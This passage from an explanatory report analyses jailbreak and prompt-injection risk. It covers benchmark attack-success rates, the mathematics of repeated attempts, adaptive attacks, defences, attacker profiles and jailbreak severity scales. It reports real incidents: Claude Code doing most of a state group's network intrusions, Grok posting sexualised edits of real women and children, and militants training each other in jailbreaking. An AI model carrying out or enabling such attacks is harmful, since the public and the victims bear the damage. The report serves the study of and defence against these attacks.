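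The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, was 94.3%. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tracker's front page lists the benchmark but not these scores, so press reports are the only source here for what they measure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the figure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. On that reading, a score of 94.3% means that at least one attack in a set of 15 nearly always succeeds, and the success rate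 of a single attack could be much lower.

As Kolter told the press, the gap between the best and worst models matters most to operators who host an open-weight model themselves, because nobody else will add safeguards for them. Gray Swan sells security products, so it has some interest in showing that models need protection, but it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the reporting.

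These figures go out of date quickly. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports an older comparison, published by Anthropic in the summer and based on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 5.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Opus 5 looks slightly better than the tracker's leader, but the tracker has since moved to version 2.0 of its benchmark, so the two results may not be comparable.

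Developers' own scores are even harder to compare. VentureBeat contrasts two of them. One measures robustness against known attacks on a single surface, and the other measures the success rate per attempt in 129 browser environments against an attacker who adapted in real time. The first kind of score will almost always look better, because a developer can prepare for attacks it has already seen.

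### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. The formula for repeated attempts on the shop's chatbot, $1-(1-p)^n$, applies here too if the attempts are independent. Solving it for $p$ turns the tracker's scores into rough rates per attack. A 2.3% chance within 15 attacks corresponds to

$$p = 1-(1-0.023)^{1/15} \approx 0.16\%,$$

while 94.3% corresponds to about 17%. On this calculation, one attack on Nemotron is about 100 times as likely to succeed as one on Gemini 4 Argon.

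Independence is doubtful, though, and the results for Opus 4.5 show by how much the formula can miss. The Decoder reports success rates at one, ten and 100 attempts:

| Attempts | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The most likely explanation is that some targets are much easier than others. If attackers had a 7.5% chance per attempt of breaking 63% of the scenarios, and could never break the rest, their average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, about 34% after ten and 63% after 100. These figures are very close to what Gray Swan found. Three data points can't prove that the scenarios divide so neatly, but whenever the chance of success varies between targets, the simple formula overestimates how often a persistent attacker will get through.

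However, an attacker can revise failed attacks and practise on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. In Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*, between 15% and 50% of attacks carried over from one model to another. An attacker can therefore make his failed attempts on a model he runs himself and send the target only the version that worked. Transfer isn't guaranteed, since 95 of the competition's successful attacks on the open-weight model Qwen worked on no closed model. Even so, limiting the number of messages per sender won't restrict the attempts an attacker makes on his own model.

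An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are can send one email to many people instead of many emails to one person. With a 0.16% chance per recipient, an email that reaches 20,000 mail agents would compromise about 32 of them on average. This average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, but the actual number could then be far from 32. If all the recipients use the same model, the email will probably either fail nearly everywhere or succeed against a great many people at once.

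### Attackers who adapt to a defence

A defence that stops every attack in a fixed test may fail against an attack designed to beat it. Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Dziemian and colleagues cite this result as a reason to keep running competitions with new scenarios, because results on an old set of attacks soon show only whether developers have seen those attacks.

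Training a model on more prompt injections doesn't necessarily protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from three universities used two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and attacked the two versions with methods that weren't used in either. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other.

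Training the model on the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They think the tool that produced more attacks kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist little beyond those. The test used only 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks already worked on them.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. But attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

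Strong results on one benchmark may not carry over to another kind of work either. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor claims it is the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% in Gray Swan's tracker, and PromptArmor has a product to sell. Still, long tasks could plausibly expose weaknesses that shorter ones miss, because the agent reads more outside text and takes more actions.

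### Training and limits on what an agent can do

Training affects whether the model follows the planted text. The developer does it once, every product built on the model benefits, and the agent can stay useful. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%. But the operator can't tell how well the training will work against an attack nobody has tried, and an operator who has chosen a weak model may get little protection from it.

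Filters and extra classifiers share this uncertainty, and a crude filter can do as much damage as the attack. In one PIPETTE experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the retrained model did. But it threw out every document it flagged, including information the agent needed, and the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards for browser agents did better. They check what the model reads and have a separate classifier review risky actions. The Space Lab reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without these safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them, though a true success rate of about 2% could also produce zero in 129 by chance.

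Limits on data and actions work at the other steps. As with the shop's customer records, they hold no matter how persuasive the text is, and the operator can confirm them by checking the agent's permissions, without predicting how a model will behave. But they make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to send mail can't reply to messages.

An operator can often limit the harm from planted text without removing a whole function. The software could let the agent send mail freely until the agent reads a message from outside the company, and require approval after that. It could also divide the work between two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. One model reads the suspicious text but has no tools, and the other has the tools but never sees that text. If the first model may return only a date and an amount from each invoice, planted text can falsify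 the amount but can't pass the second model an instruction to forward the mailbox. This works much better for invoices than for open-ended requests, where nobody knows in advance which facts the second model will need.

User approval protects less than it seems to. People can judge whether to send a named file to a named address, but they will stop reading the requests if the agent asks them 40 times a day. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that users could spot an attack in an agent's full log, because the logs are too long and complex. A short list of the agent's actions would help more, if ordinary software compiles it from the tool calls and the model can't edit it. In the case of the missed deadline, the user might have noticed the problem if a line under the summary had listed that the assistant marked one unread message as read.

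Limits protect the CV screener much less, because its only output is the rating that the applicant wants to change. The employer could strip out text that a human reader can't see, which would defeat the crudest attempts. For other attempts, the employer depends on the model's training and on someone reading the CVs of applicants who score unexpectedly well.

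## Users and operators who aim at the public

Some attackers instruct the model themselves to harm people who have never used the product. They may be users who want help with a poison, or operators who rent a model to run a fraud. The attacker consents to everything the model does, but his consent doesn't justify the harm, because other people suffer it. The own-session argument therefore fails, however private the conversation is.

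These victims also have fewer protectors than a shop or the user of a mail agent. An operator who is the attacker will set the permissions to suit the attack, and an operator whose customer is the attacker may never learn how the customer used an answer. Protection therefore falls mainly to the developer, which can refuse requests, block answers and close accounts, and to the police, who usually get involved later.

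### What each attacker lacks

A jailbreak helps an attacker only if the model can supply something the attacker lacks. A novice mostly lacks knowledge. A skilled criminal knows how to break into a company but has limited time, and so lacks labour. A state group has trained staff and money, and it gains most from speed, because the same people can then attack more targets before anyone reacts.

| Attacker | Main shortage | What a model could add | What limits its value to him |
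|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Knowledge | Explanations, and help when a step goes wrong | He can't tell a wrong answer from a right one |
| Skilled criminal | Labour | Routine work on many targets at once | Repeated refusals can take longer than doing the work himself |
| State group | Speed | Faster operations with the same staff | Staff have to check the results, and the developer may notice the operation |

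According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), mid-tier states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal gangs all lack some of the skill, staff time, hardware and budget that the most damaging cyberattacks require.

Boko Haram militants in Nigeria are another mixed case. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found that they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they used these tools in combat operations, to design explosive devices and for propaganda. They also trained members of different cells in jailbreaking, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave. A threat model therefore shouldn't assume that a novice has to invent his own jailbreak, because one competent member of a group can find a technique and teach it to the others.

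### Biological and chemical weapons

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Several people who work on biological risk cited this attack to The Irish Times because they fear AI could make it easier for a similar group to do the same.

Such an attack takes many steps, from obtaining an agent or its ingredients to producing enough of it and releasing it, and the attacker can get stuck at any of them. OpenAI hypothesizes that he would need repeated help tailored to his problems, so it worries less about one bad answer getting through than about someone who keeps getting such answers.

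This is why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Xander Davies's team tests safeguards at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model, rather than getting it to say something toxic once.

The advantage grows with the number of questions. Suppose an attacker needs answers to $k$ questions, each attempt to get an answer works with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $b$. If he keeps trying until he has every answer, his chance of finishing before a ban is

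$$\left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}\right)^k.$$

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 30 questions and faces a 5% risk of a ban after each failed attempt. If 30% of his attempts work, he has about a 4% chance of getting all the answers. With a jailbreak that works 75% of the time on any question in the field, his chance is about 61%. If the developer then raises the risk of a ban to 20%, the attacker's chance falls to about 14%, even though the jailbreak works as well as before.

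These numbers are invented, and a banned attacker can try to open another account. But the example suggests that a developer can do a lot against a universal jailbreak it hasn't found if it notices failed attempts and acts on them.

The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is weaker when the attacker is an expert. A trained biologist stuck on one step may need only one answer, and a narrow jailbreak could get it. OpenAI's threat model includes such experts as well as novices, so OpenAI can't assume a narrow jailbreak is harmless.

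OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. Without the outer layers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of test prompts in the most severe biological category. In a separate test, a system that monitors conversations caught 94.8% of high-risk biological examples. Attackers look for requests that defeat both layers, so the layers' failures won't be independent. If they were, and the two tests were comparable, a harmful answer would get past both layers about 0.3% of the time. OpenAI trains the layers separately to make them less likely to fail on the same requests.

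Getting an answer is also different from making a weapon. In a laboratory trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues compared people who could use AI models with people who had only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

If the groups were about the same size, those percentages correspond to four and five people. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from about nine percentage points worse to about six points better. A six-point gain would nearly double the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about smaller effects, which could still matter if many people tried.

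The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Its results also have little bearing on experts. Laboratory tasks leave out the steps of a real attack that no trial could ethically include, such as obtaining and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Many of the novices who got through the laboratory work would probably fail at those steps.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation provides more direct evidence that people ask for this kind of help. It found that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI made the model more capable, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*. Specialists in biology and terrorism read some of the conversations and judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in those conversations.

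Those findings are compatible with the trial, because a person can have accurate instructions and still fail in the lab. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. It added safeguards anyway, and it gives GPT-5.6 the same "High" capability rating in biology and chemistry. That precaution seems reasonable when the evidence is a small trial of older models and the possible harm is an epidemic.

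### Cyberattacks

A serious cyberattack also takes many steps, and an AI agent can carry out more of them by itself. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks because useful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needed a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort would rise exponentially.

That is true only if a refusal ends the attempt. Suppose each turn gets past the safeguards 90% of the time and the attack takes 100 turns. If the attacker has to start again after every refusal, he will need about 38,000 runs on average to succeed. If he can retry the turn that failed, he will need about 111 turns in total. A developer therefore gains far more from ending the session or blocking the account than from declining a single message.

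Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into tasks that each looked routine.

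Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group already knew how to attack a network, so it gained labour and speed. The AI's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts and notified the organisations affected. Its monitoring caught the group, but only after they had got into some networks. Anthropic is the main source for this account and published little technical evidence that outsiders could check. The 80 to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, and the AI may have been much less useful to the attackers than that suggests if they spent a lot of time correcting its errors.

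Judging each request separately wouldn't work well against such a group, because a security firm makes many of the same requests for legitimate work. This overlap probably also makes cyber misuse harder to detect than biological misuse. On OpenAI's own test sets, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber examples, compared with 94.8% in biology. OpenAI therefore also looks for patterns across an account, such as repeated attempts to chain together exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws).

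Criminals with limited resources may gain more than states from today's models. The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the model completed it in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending. OpenAI says its own tests found that the model couldn't complete an attack on well-defended targets by itself. If so, a jailbreak would help most against small organisations with poor security, which criminals can attack in large numbers.

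States and skilled criminals may still use a model for one difficult part of an operation. The Cognitive Revolution mentions that Google detected and disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. One such exploit can be enough, because the attacker can use it against everyone who runs the software.

### Attackers who pose as businesses

GTG-1002 falsely claimed to be a security firm. An operator can make the same claim in a system prompt, which models tend to trust more than a user's message, and can support it with invented earlier messages or tool results. Someone using an ordinary chat window can't do most of this. A developer that gives operators more authority therefore has to consider that an attacker may register as an operator.

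More often, the operator is honest and one of its customers is the attacker. If the developer sees only the operator's account, it has to either let the attacker continue or cut off all of the operator's customers. OpenAI lets operators attach an identifier for each user to the traffic they send, so that OpenAI can act against one person. This helps only if the operator uses the identifiers honestly, since a malicious operator could invent a new user for every request.

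Developers also relax some restrictions for customers they have vetted. OpenAI runs such programmes for biologists and security specialists, but it still monitors these customers and blocks the most dangerous requests. Attackers have reason to steal these accounts, and OpenAI requires individual members of the security programme to turn on stronger account protection to keep access to its most capable cyber models. OpenAI also has to catch front companies when it vets customers, and a state group can set one up more easily than a novice can.

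### Sexual images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Most of the targets were women who had not agreed to this, and some were children. Grok posted many of the pictures in public replies. Its developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and later said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January.

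Many of these users needed no jailbreak, because Grok did what they plainly asked. The case is still relevant to jailbreaks because anyone who bypasses the restrictions xAI added can do the same harm.

In this kind of attack, the attacker already has the photograph and needs only one request to succeed before he posts the result. If a model refuses him 99 times and then complies, the victim is no better off than if it had complied immediately. Deleting the post doesn't remove the copies that other people have saved. A narrow jailbreak that works on one photograph is therefore enough to do the full harm to the person in it, and a developer that worried only about universal jailbreaks would overlook it.

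One harmful image hurts far fewer people than a pathogen could, but making it takes no skill and almost no time, and people have already made such images on a large scale. An operator can also turn this into a business, as the Storm-2139 group did when it resold access to stolen accounts.

Blocking explicit requests isn't enough. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that a prompt that had already worked on ChatGPT also got Grok to produce images of nude women and bloody body parts. The prompt never explicitly asked for such content, so a filter that read only the request might have let it through. A classifier that examines the finished image doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. An image of an invented person does less harm than one of a real person, but a developer that learns of such a technique should check whether it also works on uploaded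 photographs.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In the summer of 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared how well leading models withstand common jailbreak techniques (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They did the study for FAR.AI, a non-profit headed by Gleave, who also co-wrote the criticism of how companies handle jailbreak reports.

The team assembled 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, and adapted most of them from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose the combinations for another 500.

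The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%) of the 72 requests in at least one field. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per field and then on 24 others. It dropped an attack from a field if the attack worked on fewer than half of the requests at either stage.

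Automated graders built on another AI model decided whether each answer counted. To count, an answer had to address the attacker's request, substantially comply with it, and contain at least half of the harmful details on a list written for that request.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
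|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the proportions were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored his attacks to any particular model or field, so Timm and colleagues think a determined attacker could find more.

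The cost also depends on the field of misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of Grok at $24. These estimates are useful for comparing models, but they all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. A novice would spend much more time and money if he had to build the tools, though he might spend much less if someone gave him a working jailbreak. For the two models that withstood the attacks, the figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak, if one exists within the search space.

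Members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the totals are more likely too low than too high. Nobody tested whether the answers were accurate or would help someone build a weapon, so an answer about a nerve agent could have counted as a success even if it was full of errors.

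Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety and security. The test wasn't comprehensive, and FAR.AI agrees. It used only prompts written in advance and sent through the API, and left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. But adding more kinds of attack could only reveal more jailbreaks that work on Gemini. Checking whether the answers were accurate is the improvement most likely to help Google's case.

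The results also suggest that developers can fix these weaknesses. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse. FAR.AI credits the success of Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, and notes that developers have publicly described the methods.

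The 75% threshold is a suitable test for attackers who need many answers. It would be a poor test for sexual images, because a technique that worked on one photograph in 20 would be a serious problem.

### The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing it had carried out by the model's launch in July 2026. Some let the model complete long tasks as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

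The two results don't contradict each other, because FAR.AI's sample of 1,000 random attacks can't show that no universal jailbreak exists. If a proportion $q$ of all possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be $(1-q)^{1000}$. That chance is still 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. This calculation is rough, since FAR.AI didn't draw every combination with equal probability and its graders miss some successes, but it shows that many universal jailbreaks could exist even if the sample contained none.

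The institute's experts also worked on one model over several rounds, whereas FAR.AI sent each model attacks that it had prepared in advance. OpenAI showed the experts the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, none of which an ordinary attacker would get. An outsider may see only a refusal, but someone with this information can see why an attack failed and change the part that failed.

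OpenAI gave the institute even deeper access in an earlier test of its biological safeguards. The testers could use versions of the model without some of its guardrails, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could examine the others separately. Such access helps testers find more weaknesses before an attacker does, but it also makes their results a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take to break the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the institute's success with GPT-5.6 Sol came from its access and how much from its skill.

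FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that the institute's experts found one for malicious cyber requests in six hours. It is therefore unlikely that FAR.AI just happened to miss an unusual flaw in GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years. With the best attack from this search, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 10% of the tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, before OpenAI improved the safeguards, and none afterwards. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's performance, so blocking provided nearly all the protection in this case.

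FAR.AI's test best represents a novice who copies techniques from a forum, so its results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are reassuring about this kind of attacker. A state group is more like the institute, except that it wouldn't see the classifiers' verdicts and could spend months on the problem instead of hours. Skilled criminals fall somewhere between the two, and many would probably give up on a well-defended model if an easier one would do.

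Attackers who adapt also do better in other tests. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study in which the technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models. Single-message attacks worked on Anthropic's models in a low single-digit percentage of cases, but attacks over several turns worked in 11% to 16%. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, at 88%, without step-by-step reasoning, and turning the reasoning on roughly halved that rate.

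Cisco's rates count individual attacks, so they don't measure how many universal jailbreaks exist, and the models are older than the ones FAR.AI tested. Failure rates also didn't rise over several turns for every model. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate for single messages but the lowest of all, about 8%, over several turns. A score on single messages is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist someone who keeps trying. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker also showed weaker safeguards against chemical and biological misuse under sustained pressure.

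### Attackers who switch models

An attacker can avoid the best-defended model by using another. If Claude refuses him, he can try Grok, and Boko Haram has already used several companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that safety therefore depends heavily on the weakest frontier model that attackers can reach. Each refusal still takes up the attacker's time and gives a company another chance to notice him, but a company that bans him can't stop him from opening an account with a competitor.

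This reduces the benefit of one developer's safeguards but doesn't remove it. If any recent model can do a task, strong safeguards on one model mostly send the attacker to another. But when only the most capable model can do the task, its safeguards protect the public even if every other model is easy to jailbreak. The developer of the most capable model therefore has the strongest reason to invest in safeguards, and can't justify weak ones by pointing to less capable competitors.

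Open-weight models make the problem harder to fix. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro and warned that people with little skill could reuse a single fixed attack on many requests. The developer of a hosted model can block such an attack for everyone after learning of it. DeepSeek can release a better version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken copy of the same model to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

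## Measuring a jailbreak against what the attacker could do anyway

An attacker who can switch to another model gains less from jailbreaking the first. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already pose. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak matters only to the extent that it lets the attacker do more than they already could with search engines, hacking tools, open-weight models and poorly defended hosted models.

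### Marginal risk

If $R_1$ is the expected harm when attackers have a jailbreak and $R_0$ is the expected harm when they don't, the marginal risk is

$$\Delta R = R_1 - R_0.$$

A tester who extracts a harmful answer has learned something about $R_1$ but nothing about $R_0$.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. Suppose a gang breaks into dental practices' computers to demand ransoms, and might use a jailbroken model to look for weak points in the practices' web servers. The analyst (1) describes this threat, (2) estimates how often such gangs already succeed with free scanning software, and (3) considers existing defences, such as regular updates. The analyst then (4) gathers evidence of what the model adds, for example by having testers attack similar servers with and without it, (5) considers how easily the practices could defend against any new risk, perhaps by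 running the same model on their own servers first, and (6) states the uncertainties, such as whether the testers were as skilled as the gang.

The fourth step is expensive. A cheaper test is to give the same task to another company's model. If that model succeeds, the gang had an alternative, but the test doesn't show that the gang knew about it or could have afforded it.

The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst includes in the baseline. An open-weight model belongs there if the attacker has the hardware to run it, but not necessarily if the attacker is a teenager with a phone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach.

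The baseline should also include hosted models with weaker safeguards, though using one takes some effort. In two November 2026 reports on Gray Swan's tracker, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average for Neon and 71 for Astra. Neon would then be a low-effort substitute for Astra, provided its answers were as useful to the attacker, which these rates don't measure.

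### Answers that a jailbreak makes worse

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored answers by how specific and convincing they were, and found that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates produced little of use. Jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to reduce its abilities.

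It is hard to mark an answer about a weapon without knowing the correct one. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking them. They could then compare the answers with the known solutions. Across eight jailbreaks, accuracy fell by as much as 92%. They called this loss the jailbreak tax. If $U_0$ is the accuracy of the unrestricted model and $U_J$ the accuracy of the jailbroken one, the tax is

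$$\frac{U_0 - U_J}{U_0}.$$

A large jailbreak tax can remove the uplift entirely. Suppose a model would answer 80% of an attacker's questions correctly if it had no safeguards, and an open-weight model he can download would answer 50%. If a jailbreak halves the first model's accuracy to 40%, he would do better with the download. The jailbreak helps him only if the tax is below 37.5%.

Jailbreaks can no longer be expected to make current models much less capable. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on cybersecurity tasks fell from 83.6% to 83.0%, which implies a jailbreak tax of only about 0.7%. The UK institute's jailbreaks didn't seem to weaken the model either. OpenAI's figure comes from the best attack in a long automated search, and a clumsier one copied from a forum could still ruin many answers. But a competent attacker will try several techniques and keep one that does little damage.

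### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which puts the baseline first. It rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

The first axis, capability gain, is how far one successful jailbreak takes the attacker beyond the tools and information he already has. To get the top score of 4, the output must be expert-level or save experts a lot of time, and its misuse must have severe consequences. Errors in the output lower the score. If a model lists 50 suspected flaws and only an expert can pick out the three real ones, the attacker still needs an expert.

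Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Anthropic gives breadth more weight when an attack takes several steps, because a broad technique is more likely to work for every step.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low. Hacking skill counts under capability gain, so a jailbreak that is awkward to use but produces expert work would score low on ease of weaponization and high on capability gain.

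Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Adding the scores makes sense if the points are roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets and needs a tenth of the effort is then about 100 times as dangerous. But if the capability gain is zero, the product is zero however broad the jailbreak is, while the sum of the scores can still be positive. Anthropic therefore adds a rule that scoring stops at CJS-0 in that case.

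Assessors can raise the provisional level at their discretion but can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a fault that will take a long time to fix, a combination with other known jailbreaks, and a single output that is severe enough on its own. Without the last reason, a narrow jailbreak that let an attacker find one critical flaw in widely used software could be rated too low because it scores nothing for breadth.

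### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging component used in many Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic gives three versions of a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model to identify the flaw.

The model behaves in essentially the same way in all three versions. Two are set in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool or model can yet find Log4Shell. The jailbreak therefore gives the attacker a capability he couldn't otherwise get, and it rates above zero. In the third, the attacker uses a present-day model. The flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

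This result is reasonable as long as the jailbroken model only identifies the flaw. Some servers still run old software, so a model that could break into thousands of them without supervision might be a serious threat even though the flaw is well known. The assessor would then have to compare the model with tools that carry out such attacks, because a scanner only detects the flaw.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

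The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale in the meantime. The Forum also plans to test the scale on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari's *Explained*.

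| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Highest capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or much faster work for experts | 3: about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Lowest breadth or scope | One vulnerability | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique |
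| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| If there is no capability gain | CJS-0, and scoring stops | Ordinary policies and security ratings apply |

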